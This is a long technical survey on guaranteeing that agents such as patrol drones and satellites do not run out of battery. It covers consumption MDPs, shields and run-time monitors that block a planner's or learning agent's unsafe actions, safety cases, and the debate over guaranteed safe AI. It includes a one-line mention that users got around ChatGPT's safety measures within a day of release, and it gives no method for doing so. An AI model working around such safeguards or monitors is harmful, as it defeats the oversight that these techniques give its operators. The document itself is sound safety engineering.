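| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

At the strictest of these levels, the ship stays safe mostly by giving up the voyage. Its chance of reaching the port can't exceed 0.669 however much risk the operator accepts, and it reaches that maximum before the safety requirement is lowered to 0.65. Compared with a fixed strategy built from the same linear program, switching raised the chance of reaching the port by at most 16%, from 0.138 to 0.160, and at several safety levels it made no difference. The large gap in the small example may therefore not be typical.

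### How far to trust the number

A probability below one depends on the exact probabilities in the model. In the example with the yard, raising the chance of ending up there from 0.1 to 0.2, and lowering the chance of reaching u by the same amount, reduces the best probability of delivery from 5/6 to 5/7. The drone's battery remains safe in both cases because Fu and colleagues still require safety on every run, so an estimate replaces only the guarantee of delivery.

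With a risk limit, the safety half of the guarantee also becomes an estimate. Omidi and colleagues estimated the ship's movements from 100 simulated disturbances for each state and action, and they note that their guarantees hold for the estimated model but not necessarily for the original system. An outcome with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples. Small errors also add up over many steps. A risk of 0.0005 per step gives a 95% chance of surviving 100 steps, but if the true risk is 0.001, the chance is only 90%.

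An agent with a 95% chance of surviving each mission has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten in a row. If it survives each mission with probability one, it also survives any number of them with probability one.

Drawing lots adds a difficulty for the agent's supervisor. The patrol drone's 10% risk is an average over the draw. If the draw selects the attempt, the risk on that flight is 50%, and an operator who would not accept that risk should not rely on the average.

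## Protecting planners that see only part of the state or were learned

Many robots use planners that simulate possible futures before each move, or that learned by trial and error which actions work well, instead of following a table computed in advance. These planners can account for speed, cost and other preferences, but they don't guarantee that the battery will last. A shield adds this guarantee without replacing the planner. An engineer computes the minimal levels once, and the shield then blocks every action after which survival would no longer be certain.

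### Three decisions at the junction

In the patrol example, returning from s to r is safe with at least 2 units, and an attempt is safe with at least 10. The shield compares these numbers with the drone's charge:

| Charge at s | Return | Attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | allowed | allowed |
| 9 | allowed | blocked |
| 1 | blocked | blocked |

With 12 units, the planner can choose freely. With 9, an attempt would succeed half the time, but a failure would leave the drone at s with 1 unit, so the shield allows only the return. With 1 unit, the drone cannot get back to r, and no shield can prevent it from running out. A drone that started with enough charge and followed the shield never reaches this state unless the model is wrong, for example because a headwind used more energy than the engineer allowed for. The software needs an emergency rule for this case, such as landing on the spot.

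Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Their shield either gives the planner a list of allowed actions to choose from or replaces any choice that would break the requirement. The engineer does not have to understand how the planner works, because the guarantee holds whatever actions the planner picks. The shield needs a model of the environment, but a coarse one is enough if it covers everything the real environment can do.

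A shield of this kind never lets the agent break the requirement, and it never interferes with a strategy that already meets it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can do both once some risk is acceptable. Suppose an operator accepts a 50% risk of losing a drone, and the wind carries the drone to one of two places with equal probability. In each place it can fly home or take a detour that is certain to empty its battery. A strategy that takes the detour in only one place has an acceptable risk of 50%, but a strategy that takes it in both has a risk of 100%. The shield's decision can depend on where the drone is, but not on what the planner would have done in the other place. It must therefore either block an acceptable strategy or let an unacceptable one through. The battery guarantee avoids this problem because it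 allows no risk.

### Keeping the target within reach

A shield that protects only the battery may let the agent lose its chance of reaching the target. For example, it would allow the earlier shortcut that may end at a charger in a closed yard, because the drone can survive there. A shield that uses the levels from the Büchi calculation also preserves the chance of reaching the target, so it blocks the shortcut at every level.

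Neither shield ensures that the drone reaches t. With 19 units at s, both allow the attempt and the return, and a planner that always prefers the return flies back and forth between r and s forever. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, therefore require the agent to be fair, meaning that if it is in the same situation infinitely often, it must take every allowed action there infinitely often. They prove that a fair agent reaches the target with probability one if its shield keeps the target reachable. For example, if the drone makes an attempt with probability at least 1/10 whenever it has 19 units at s, each such visit leads to t with probability at least 1/20, and the coin argument applies.

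Junges and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning strategies are fair because they randomize over all actions. But learning programs often explore less as they improve. If the chance of an attempt shrinks fast enough with each visit, the drone may never make one, as with the earlier coin whose chance of heads kept falling. A finished planner that no longer randomizes may not be fair either. An engineer can solve this by switching to the computed counter strategy whenever the planner has not reached the target for a fixed number of steps. The counter strategy still works because the shield has kept the drone at or above the minimal level.

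### When the agent does not know where it is

A drone with a poor position sensor may not know its state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding to an MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent sees only the observations, so its strategy has to treat two histories alike if they look the same.

The agent can use what it has seen to work out how likely each state is. For a probability-one guarantee, it needs only the *belief support*, the set of states it may be in. After each action, the agent updates this set by collecting every state the action could lead to from any state in the old set, then removing those that do not fit the new observation.

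Suppose a failed attempt can take the patrol drone to either u or v, which it cannot tell apart. Its belief support is then {u, v}. It needs 5 units at u and 4 at v, so it must have at least 5. When it continues, the drop in its battery shows where it was. A drop of 1 unit means it was at u and is now at v, and a drop of 2 means it was at v and is now at s.

Having enough charge for every state in the set does not always guarantee that the agent can reach the goal. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, give an example in which an agent leaves a charger and arrives at p or q, which look the same. One action leads to the goal from p and into a trap from q, and the other action does the reverse. An agent that could tell p from q would need only 1 unit of charge, but for one that can't, no amount guarantees reaching the goal. The trap has a charger,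 so the agent would not run out of charge there, but it could never leave.

### Computing a shield on belief supports

Ajdarów and colleagues turn the partially observable problem into a consumption MDP. Each state of the new model is a pair of a belief support and a token, which marks one state in the support as a guess at the true one. The model needs the token because a lucky route to the goal runs through particular states, not through sets of them. The algorithm works as follows:

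1. Build the model. Each action moves the support to one that can follow it, and the token to a state that can follow the guessed one. If the new observation rules out the guess, the token stays empty from then on.
2. For each pair, compute the smallest level from which the agent can stay safe and has some chance of reaching the goal.
3. If this level is infinite at a charger for even one state that the token could mark, stop counting that belief support as a charger, wherever the token is.
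4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.
5. For each belief support and action, record the smallest level at which every possible outcome leaves the agent with enough.

Step 3 is necessary because a strategy in the new model could depend on the token, while the real agent does not know whether the guess is right. The goal must therefore be reachable from every state the agent may be in. In the example with p and q, the algorithm first deletes the charger in the trap. Either action at {p, q} may now strand the agent, so the algorithm also deletes the charger where the agent started and correctly finds that no solution exists.

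The resulting shield is exact. It allows every strategy that is safe and reaches the goal with probability one, and it blocks every action after which no such strategy remains. The running time is exponential in the number of states but polynomial in the number of digits of the capacity.

The agent has to know its resource level because the shield compares this level with the recorded thresholds. If the level were hidden too, belief supports would consist of pairs of place and level. In the patrol example, the five places form 31 possible belief supports, but the 105 pairs of place and level would form more than 10³¹.

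The shield can work with an inexact gauge as long as the error is limited. If the drone's gauge can be wrong by up to 1.5 units and shows 11, the drone has at least 9.5, so the shield rounds down to 9 and blocks the attempt. Ajdarów and colleagues also assume that the agent can always recognize a charger, because otherwise it might count on a refill that never happened.

### Tests with a search planner

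Ajdarów and colleagues combined their shield with POMCP, a planner for POMDPs. Before each move, POMCP simulates many possible futures and picks the action with the lowest estimated cost. The combined program, FiPOMDP, tracks the resource level and the belief support in every simulated future, and it restricts both simulated and real moves to actions the shield allows.

The program's choices approach optimal as it runs more simulations, but only over a fixed number of steps ahead. The shield therefore guarantees that the battery never runs out, while progress towards the goal depends on how well the planner searches.

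The tests covered three tasks. In the first, an agent must guess which of two doors hides a tiger, and listening at the doors uses energy. The second uses the underwater vehicle from earlier tests, now with a sensor that may report a neighbouring cell. In the third, an electric car drives through Manhattan, and its energy use depends on traffic conditions it cannot see. The results below are averages over 1,000 runs for the tiger task and 100 for each of the others.

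| Task | Battery lasted, with / without shield | Reached goal in time, with / without shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, unreliable hearing | 100% / 86.8% | 57.3% / 48.5% | under 1 s |
| Underwater vehicle, 8 by 8 grid | 100% / 61% | 98% / 60% | 11 s |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 by 20 grid | 100% / 6% | 87% / 5% | 494 s |
| Car in Manhattan | 100% / 99% | 50% / 56% | 65 s |

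On the large grid, the planner without a shield almost always ran out of energy. This comparison may overstate the shield's benefit, because the unshielded planner treated an empty battery as no worse than failing to reach the goal. A heavier penalty might have made it run out less often, but would not have guaranteed that it never did.

In Manhattan, the unshielded car reached the goal more often than the shielded one. Ajdarów and colleagues attribute this to a quick route that the shield forbids because it carries a small risk of running out of resources. That is plausible, but the gap of 6 percentage points could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 7 points with 100 runs each.

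The shield was quick to compute even though 400 cells have 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, probably because few of these subsets can occur. Each sensor reading leaves at most five possible cells, so there are at most 31 subsets per reading and 12,400 in total. Similarly, the car's location is known, and only three traffic conditions are uncertain. The method would be much slower for a vehicle that could be almost anywhere on the map.

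On the largest grid, FiPOMDP took 34 seconds per decision. Search took most of that time, since POMCP without the shield took 29 seconds.

### What no algorithm can decide

Deciding whether an agent with partial observation can reach a target with probability one and never enter a forbidden state is EXPTIME-complete. The problem is as hard as any solvable in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

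Other objectives are harder still. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) collects the known results and adds those for finite-memory strategies. In the table below, "undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. A coBüchi objective requires the agent to eventually stay within a given set of states forever, like the earlier drone that had to settle near its charger.

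| Objective | Probability one, any strategy | Probability one, finite memory | Probability above a given threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| coBüchi | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Parity | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

The results for finite memory matter most in practice, because every real computer has finite memory, but the amount needed may be very large. For a coBüchi objective in a model with n states, the paper's bound is 2⁶ⁿ memory states, or about a billion for n = 5. Remembering only the belief support is enough for Büchi objectives, but not always for coBüchi objectives. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) builds on the Büchi result to plan for missions written in temporal logic.

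The last column matters to engineers who would accept a success probability below one. For a fully observable agent, they can compute the highest probability by unfolding the battery levels. Under partial observation, no algorithm can compute it in general, and Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) point out that even approximating it is undecidable for reachability. Engineers then have to plan over a fixed number of steps, as FiPOMDP does, or restrict themselves to special classes of models.

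### Growing a set of winning situations

Junges and colleagues found a way to compute shields without listing every belief support. Their program uses a solver for logical formulas to search for simple strategies that choose actions by the latest observation alone. When it finds one that succeeds from some belief supports, it adds to the model an imaginary action that means "follow this strategy from here". Later searches can use this action, so the program builds complicated strategies out of simple ones.

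The maze example shows why this helps. Three cells look the same, but the agent has to go north in two of them and south in the third, so no single rule for that observation works. An agent that knows it is in one of the first two can go north and then switch to a strategy the program has already found.

One test concerns a rover that gets noisy readings of its position and battery. On a 6 by 6 grid with a capacity of 8, the model has 270 states and about 560 trillion belief supports. The program found a strategy for the starting position in 2 seconds. After 6 seconds it had a set of about 120 billion belief supports from which the rover can succeed. A standard model checker needed 219 seconds. The program may miss some belief supports from which the rover can succeed, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but does not invalidate the guarantee.

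The battery level is part of the state in this model, so a larger capacity means more states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) solves this problem for the same rover by splitting the model into parts, computing a shield for each, and allowing only actions that all the shields allow.

| Grid and capacity | One shield | Several smaller shields |
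|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8, capacity 10 | 109 s | 24 s |
| 10 by 10, capacity 12 | 816 s | 150 s |
| 16 by 16, capacity 18 | timed out | 860 s |

Combining shields can leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose the patrol drone is at s with 9 units, and a second shield, which prevents collisions, blocks the move to r because another drone is there. The battery shield blocks the attempt, so no action remains. The theorem by Carr and colleagues shows that allowed actions never lead to a forbidden state, but not that an allowed action always exists. An engineer has to check this separately.

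### Shields for learning agents

A shield can protect a learning agent from its first training run if the engineer knows the part of the environment that matters for the constraint. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for finite MDPs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to uncertain probabilities, where the shield must work in the worst case.

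Hard limits on a resource are easy to enforce if the agent can always stop using it. The method in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) blocks every action that would exceed the remaining budget, which is sufficient because doing nothing is always possible and uses none of the resource. A drone in the air cannot stop using its battery. The same check would let it make an attempt from s with 5 units, and a failure would leave it at u with an empty battery. A battery shield therefore has to look ahead to the next charger.

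The guarantee is weaker if the shield itself relies on learned estimates. In *ProSh* (2025), the agent may exceed its budget for expected costs by an amount that depends on the error of the estimate. The main version of the shield in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the agent less likely to take actions that would exceed the budget but does not rule them out.

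Even a perfect estimate of the average would not protect a battery, for the same reason that a budget for average use does not.

Shields can reduce performance, since the most rewarding strategy may involve a small risk. Heck and colleagues note that a shield that tolerates no risk may block most actions if nearly all of them have a small chance of leading to failure. When the patrol drone has a capacity of 10, such a shield would block every attempt to leave r.

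Some shields allow a little risk at each step, but Heck and colleagues show that these small risks can add up to more than the operator accepts. They propose shields that start strict and permit more as they process records of what the agent does. These shields keep the total risk within the limit, but they may need many records.

A shield can improve performance during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that had to cross slippery ground next to lava. Agents with a shield earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The agent without a shield eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training. These shields tolerated a small risk, so the test does not show how a probability-one shield would affect performance. Carr and colleagues attribute faster learning to shielded runs lasting longer before they fail,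 which gives the agent more chances to find a reward that is hard to reach.

### What data cannot establish

Every proof in this field starts from a list of possible outcomes. No finite amount of experience is enough by itself for an agent to learn this list.

Suppose a drone has made 10,000 attempts, and all of them ended at t or u. These may be the only possible outcomes, or a gust may carry the drone into a lake once in a million attempts. Even if such gusts occur, there is about a 99% chance that none would appear in 10,000 attempts, so the data would almost always look the same in both cases. A test that approves the harmless system with probability 95% would therefore approve the dangerous one with probability at least 94%. Yet a drone that patrols forever in the dangerous system ends up in the lake with probability one. Van der Vegt and colleagues note that any non-zero probability,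 "however small it is", can break an almost-sure guarantee.

More data does not solve the problem, because a dataset of any size can miss a gust that is rare enough. Trial and error is also dangerous, because the drone can learn about the lake only by falling into it.

The engineer therefore needs knowledge from outside the samples, such as a list of possible outcomes based on physics or a map. Junges and colleagues need only this list of outcomes, not their probabilities. Carr and colleagues warn, however, that a shielded agent may still fail if the list does not match the real system.

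Another possibility is to assume a lower limit on the probabilities of outcomes, which the earlier method for certifying reachability from samples also needs. If every outcome of an attempt has a probability of at least one in 1,000, the chance that 10,000 attempts all miss a given outcome is at most about one in 22,000. The engineer can then state with high confidence that the model is complete and that the strategy succeeds with probability one in that model. The confidence never reaches 100%, so a report on the drone should give it alongside the guarantee.

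## Judging the guarantee as safety evidence

A reviewer who has to approve a drone for a patrol wants to know whether it will run out of charge. The theorem applies only to a mathematical model of the drone. Extending the result to the actual drone depends on several further claims that the proof does not cover.

Engineers often present such claims as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires one. For the battery promise, the argument has five parts:

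| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The algorithm is correct for every model that meets its conditions | The published proof |
| Software | The program produced a correct table for this model | An independent check of the table |
| Model | It lists every possible outcome, and no move uses more than its stated cost | Engineering analysis, flight data, safety margins |
| Sensor | The drone has at least as much charge as it assumes | Calibration, including cold and old batteries |
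| Execution | The drone takes the action in the table, in time | Tests on the real hardware |

All five have to hold. If the only flaw is a gauge that reads 2 units too high, the patrol drone may make an attempt from s with only 9 units, one fewer than it needs to survive a failure.

A reviewer needs to check the model most closely and the theorem least. Blahoudek and colleagues published the theorem's full proofs in 2021, and a program can test whether every loop of moves uses some charge. For each simplification in the model, the reviewer should ask whether it makes the computed risk too high or too low. In their study of the satellite GOMX-1, for example, Hermanns and colleagues left out power-saving modes, which is harmless because it makes the computed risk too high. They also assumed a constant battery temperature, which could make the risk too high or too low.

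### Checking the strategy without trusting the solver

A solver may contain a bug, or an engineer may load the wrong table. The reviewer can look for both kinds of mistake without reading the solver's code, because checking a finished strategy is much simpler than finding one. Fixing the strategy turns the unfolded model into a Markov chain, which a short program can explore:

1. Start with a pair in which the drone may begin.
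2. Look up the action and add every pair to which it can lead.
3. Repeat this for the new pairs until no more appear.
4. Confirm that no action uses more charge than the drone has.
5. Confirm that a target is reachable from every pair.

Suppose the patrol drone starts at s with 19 units, makes an attempt if it has at least 10, and otherwise returns to r. The program finds ten pairs:

| Pair | Action | Possible next pairs | Fewest moves to t |
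|---|---|---|---|
| (s, 19) | attempt | (t, 14), (u, 14) | 1 |
| (u, 14) | continue | (v, 13) | 3 |
| (v, 13) | continue | (s, 11) | 2 |
| (s, 11) | attempt | (t, 6), (u, 6) | 1 |
| (u, 6) | continue | (v, 5) | 5 |
| (v, 5) | continue | (s, 3) | 4 |
| (s, 3) | return | (r, 1) | 3 |
| (r, 1) | leave | (s, 19) | 2 |
| (t, 14) | leave | (s, 19) | 0 |
| (t, 6) | leave | (s, 19) | 0 |

The drone always has enough charge for its next move, and t is always reachable. The drone therefore visits t infinitely often with probability one, by the classical test that van der Vegt and colleagues restate.

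This check covers only one starting level. A programmer might forget the trip from s back to r and set the threshold for an attempt at 8 instead of 10. The drone in the table never has 8 or 9 units at s, so the faulty strategy would pass. But a drone that starts at s with 17 units has 9 after one failure, tries again, and may end up at s with 1 unit, too few to return to r. The reviewer should either start the search from every permitted pair, of which the patrol example has 94, or approve only the starting levels that the search covered.

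If a large map and a finely measured battery produce too many pairs to list, the reviewer can check the table's entries instead. The lowest level at which an entry applies must be at least the value of its action, computed from the minimal levels. For an attempt from s, an entry that starts at 10 passes and one that starts at 8 fails. At a charger, the value must not exceed the capacity. These comparisons cover all charge levels at once, however large the battery is.

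To check that the agent can reach a target, the checker can use the round in which the solver found each entry. At every level where an entry applies, at least one outcome of its action must lead to a target or to an entry from an earlier round. Round numbers cannot decrease forever, so some sequence of outcomes leads from every entry to a target.

Another option is to fix the strategy in the unfolded model and give the result to Storm, the model checker that Blahoudek and colleagues used in their speed comparison. This catches errors in the solver but not errors in a model file that both programs read. Both programs must also apply refills at the same point, either on arrival or on departure. The formula given to Storm must express the Büchi objective exactly, which the formula used in the speed comparison did not.

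None of these checks shows that the minimal levels are as low as possible. This doesn't matter for safety, because a level that is too high only makes the drone more cautious.

### How much risk remains

The probability of running out of charge is exactly zero in the model, and for the real drone it is at most the probability that some part of the safety case is false.

Suppose the model omits a harmful outcome, such as a gust that carries the drone into a lake, and this outcome has a probability of 0.0001 at each step. The chance that it occurs within n steps is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ:

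| Steps | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the outcome | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |

To keep the risk over 10,000 steps below 1%, the probability per step would have to be about one in a million.

Flight tests can hardly establish a probability this low. After n steps without an incident, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the probability of an incident per step is below about 3/n, because if it were higher, the chance of at least one incident in those steps would have been more than 95%. Establishing a limit of one in a million therefore takes about three million steps without an incident, which is nearly six years of flying if each step lasts a minute.

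Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing help, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is fairly weak evidence, since a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. They point out that the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to sharing the road with them.

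Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula that accounts for possible errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a strategy's guarantee proven for n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this lower bound is about 37%.

The formula is correct if ε limits the risk at each step given that the model has been right so far. Otherwise it can be too optimistic. Suppose the model will fail at exactly one of the 10,000 steps, and each step is equally likely. The probability of a failure at any one step is only 0.0001, but a failure during the mission is certain. A reviewer who knows only the probability for each step should use the bound 1 − nε, which is zero in this case.

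The reviewer can add up the risks from the parts of the safety case. If the chance of a harmful error during the mission is at most 0.1% for the software, 0.5% for the model, 0.2% for the sensor and 0.2% for the execution, the chance of any harmful error is at most 1%, even if the errors are related.

Failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components that each fail at a rate of 1/n then have a combined failure rate of 1/n². For example, two gauges that each read too high on one flight in 1,000 would both do so on only one flight in a million. But if cold weather causes the error, both gauges may be wrong on the same flights, in which case the second adds almost no protection.

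### Battery ageing

The proof assumes that every refill restores the same capacity, but real batteries lose capacity with use. *Mastering operational limitations of LEO satellites* (Nies, Stenger and colleagues, 2018) reports laboratory measurements on the type of cell that powered the small satellite GomX-3. The capacity fell very slowly for about 130 full charge-discharge cycles, after which the loss per cycle was up to five times as large.

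This makes early data misleading. Suppose the drone's 20-unit battery loses 0.01 units of capacity per cycle for the first 130 cycles and 0.05 units per cycle after that. The patrol needs a capacity of at least 11 units. An engineer who extrapolated from the early measurements would expect the battery to last 900 cycles, but its capacity falls to 11 units after 284.

A drone that counts its charge instead of measuring it runs out sooner. Suppose its real capacity has fallen to 18 but the counter still resets to 20. The drone arrives at s with 17 units while the counter shows 19. After two failures, it has 1 unit left and the counter shows 3, so the drone tries to return to r and runs out.

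In this example, the capacity falls below 19 after only 100 cycles, and the counter becomes unsafe. Resetting the counter to the true capacity fixes this, because the thresholds at s, u and v do not depend on the capacity. The drone then returns to r after one failure. Below a capacity of 11, no strategy can guarantee the patrol, and the operator has to replace the battery or end the mission.

The operator should therefore measure the capacity regularly and compute the strategy for the lowest value expected before the next measurement. The operator must also recompute it if moves use more energy than the model allows, a charger closes, or a new outcome appears. Switching to the new strategy is safest at a charger that is still usable, because a drone in the air may have less charge than the new minimal level.

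With regular reviews, each guarantee covers only the period until the next review. The battery guarantee still holds, because a drone that can never run out cannot run out before the review. The target guarantee becomes weaker, because it sets no deadline. The patrol drone misses t on ten charges in a row with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. A safety case for ten charges should report that figure instead of claiming that the drone reaches t with probability one.

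The strategy also affects how fast the battery ages. In a doctoral thesis on energy use in satellites, Wognsen found that precise battery models make large safety margins unnecessary, but that pushing a battery to its limit shortens its life over hundreds of cycles. *Unseen Cost of Space Computing* (2026) compares four rules for assigning computing tasks to satellites. For tasks that need little power, choosing a satellite with enough sunlight caused almost no battery degradation. For tasks that needed more power and had to draw on the batteries, the better rules accounted for the state of each battery.

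A similar trade-off might apply to the patrol drone. Its battery can fall to 1 unit with two attempts per charge, but never falls below 9 with one. With one attempt, the drone is slower and recharges more often, but its battery might last longer.

### Fixed reserves and computed levels

Pilots have long used fixed reserves. In the United States, an aeroplane on a daytime flight under visual flight rules must carry enough fuel to reach its first planned landing place and then fly for another 30 minutes. The trip fuel depends on the route and weather forecast, while the 30 minutes are a fixed margin for anything the calculation missed.

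Like the fuel for a trip, a minimal level depends on where the drone is and on the worst outcome in the model, but it includes no margin for outcomes outside the model. A flat reserve is meant to provide a margin, but it doesn't depend on where the drone is. If the patrol drone may do anything as long as it has more than 6 units, it can start an attempt from s with 9 and end up stranded. At v, where it needs only 4 units to stay safe, the same reserve is larger than necessary.

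An engineer can combine the two by subtracting a reserve from the capacity and computing the strategy for the rest. The patrol drone has 20 units and needs a capacity of 11, so it can hold back up to 9:

| Reserve | Attempts per charge | Average steps from s to t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 unit | 2 | 4 2/3 |
| 2 to 9 units | 1 | 6 |
| 10 units or more | no guaranteed patrol | |

The drone is no slower with a reserve of 9 units than with a reserve of 2, so if the engineer wants more than 1 unit in reserve, there is no reason to choose fewer than 9.

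### Experience in orbit

Satellite operators have tried both small and large reserves. The Danish company GomSpace built GomX-3, a 3-kilogram satellite that left the International Space Station in October 2015. Solar panels charged its battery, which had to power the satellite in the Earth's shadow. If the charge fell below 40%, the satellite switched off all non-essential equipment, a state called Safe Mode.

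Nies and colleagues planned the satellite's tasks in two steps. One program looked for the most valuable schedule using a simple battery model without the delays of a real battery. A second program tested this schedule on the kinetic battery model, with random variation in the load and the starting charge, and computed the risk of falling below 40%. They describe three schedules that the satellite carried out:

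| Schedule | Lowest charge allowed in the plan | Lowest charge planned | Computed risk | Safe Mode entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015, 24 hours | 40% | 40.3% | 19.3% | 2 |
| February 2016, 36 hours | 55% | 69.0% | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0 |
| March 2016, 60 hours | 55% | 55.9% | about 0.003% | 0 |

Three schedules are too few to measure the effect of the larger reserve, especially since the later two also started with a fuller battery. They do show that an extremely small computed risk can mean little. According to Nies and colleagues, the Safe Mode entries in November indicate that the planning data did not match the satellite's real energy budget. In February the engineers found a mistake in the power data that had made the predictions too pessimistic. With inputs this uncertain, nobody can know that the real risk is below 10⁻⁵⁰. That figure assumes the model's inputs are right, and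 the chance that one was wrong must have been far higher.

*Battery-aware scheduling in low orbit*, another paper about the same satellite, describes the aim as "hard guarantees" that the battery never gets critically low. The results in the table are weaker because they bound a probability and do not cover every run.

A later GomSpace satellite, GOMX-4A, operated for 758 consecutive hours in April and May 2021 on plans that took its battery into account. *On the Automation, Optimization, and In-Orbit Validation of Intelligent Satellite Constellation Operations* (Stock, Fraire and colleagues, 2022) describes two of these days in detail. Before each suitable pass over the ground station, software used the latest voltage and current measurements to compute a new 24-hour plan.

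The first plan assumed a charge of 75% and predicted that it would fall to 63% by the time the second plan took over. The software then raised its estimate by about 5% based on the measurements. It made no correction for the third plan and raised the estimate again for the fourth, so the predictions erred on the safe side. The fifth plan failed to upload, but the fourth extended far enough ahead for the satellite to continue with it.

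For comparison, Stock and colleagues computed a single plan for the whole two days without any new measurements. Frequent replanning allowed one more data download and six more sessions on the link to another satellite than this plan did, but two fewer sessions of aircraft tracking. Correcting the model regularly therefore made the satellite more productive as well as limiting the effect of errors.

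Neither satellite used a consumption MDP. Their solar panels charged the batteries gradually, and the software planned fixed schedules instead of strategies that respond to chance events. Blahoudek and colleagues tested their algorithms in simulation, so those tests do not show how well a consumption MDP matches a real vehicle after months of use.

The assumption that chargers keep working can also fail. In June 2018 a dust storm blocked the sunlight that NASA's Mars rover Opportunity needed for its solar panels, and the rover never made contact again. This would be a reload state that stops working, which a consumption MDP does not allow.

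### Monitoring during the mission

Nobody can prove in advance that a model will always match reality, but the drone can monitor for signs of a mismatch. The standards organisation ASTM calls this run-time assurance. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) covers aircraft with functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods, such as a machine-learning autopilot. A safety monitor tracks the aircraft's behaviour, and a switch can hand control to a simpler recovery function. For a battery, the minimal levels could serve as the monitor's limits, as in a shield, and the counter strategy could serve as the recovery function.

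The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands, but the complex function does not have to. Its developers can therefore update it after the first approval with less paperwork. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind a revision of the standard. Following the standard does not by itself show that a drone is safe. The engineer still has to turn it into requirements for the particular aircraft and test that the aircraft meets them, and the ASTM standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software.

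A battery monitor should also compare the energy each move uses with the amount the model predicts. Suppose a headwind raises the energy used by an attempt from 5 to 7 units. If a drone starts the attempt with 10 units and fails, it arrives at u with 3 units but needs 5 there, so the monitor detects the error too late.

If the drone makes an attempt only when it has at least 12 units, it arrives at u with at least 5 and can return to r, as long as the other moves use no more than planned. The operator can then correct the model before the next attempt. This threshold limits the drone to one attempt per charge, so getting from s to t takes an average of 6 steps instead of 4 2/3.

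### Hazards outside the guarantee

"Safe" here means only that the battery won't run out, so a drone with a safe strategy can still hit a power line or lose a motor. Engineers can add some of these hazards to the model as forbidden states, but if a motor can fail at any moment and cause a crash, no strategy can rule that out.

An attacker can do more harm than chance. An attacker who can only choose among the outcomes in the model, like the opponent who replaced chance in the earlier comparison, can keep the drone from reaching t but cannot empty its battery. If the attacker can also block the charger or falsify the gauge, the battery guarantee fails too.

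The goal itself may also be harmful. The algorithm computes a strategy for any set of targets, including places where the drone would do damage. A guarantee of arrival makes such a drone more dangerous, so the reviewer has to assess the mission's purpose separately.

### The dispute over model-based guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general, an approach they call "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The battery guarantee is a small example, with the consumption MDP as the world model, the two-part promise as the specification and the check of the table as the verifier.

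They first point to the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Civil engineering is a more encouraging precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because its supporters now have to show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer them to study the threats directly.

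*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, quotes another critic on the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing computer's software would run correctly. The verification did not show that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

The co-author accepts that every model differs from reality but argues that a model can give a reliable limit without being exact. For example, it can leave a temperature unspecified but still show that it will stay below 50 degrees. Rounding energy use up in a consumption MDP likewise gives an upper limit rather than an exact value.

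The main question is whether a model's limits can be loose enough to be true and still tight enough to allow a useful strategy. If an attempt uses at most c units, the patrol drone needs c + 5 at s and arrives there from r with 19, so the patrol is possible for any c up to 14. An engineer who expects an attempt to use 5 units but is sure only that it uses no more than 14 can still guarantee the patrol. No strategy exists if the limit is 15, or if the model allows the wind to carry the drone anywhere.

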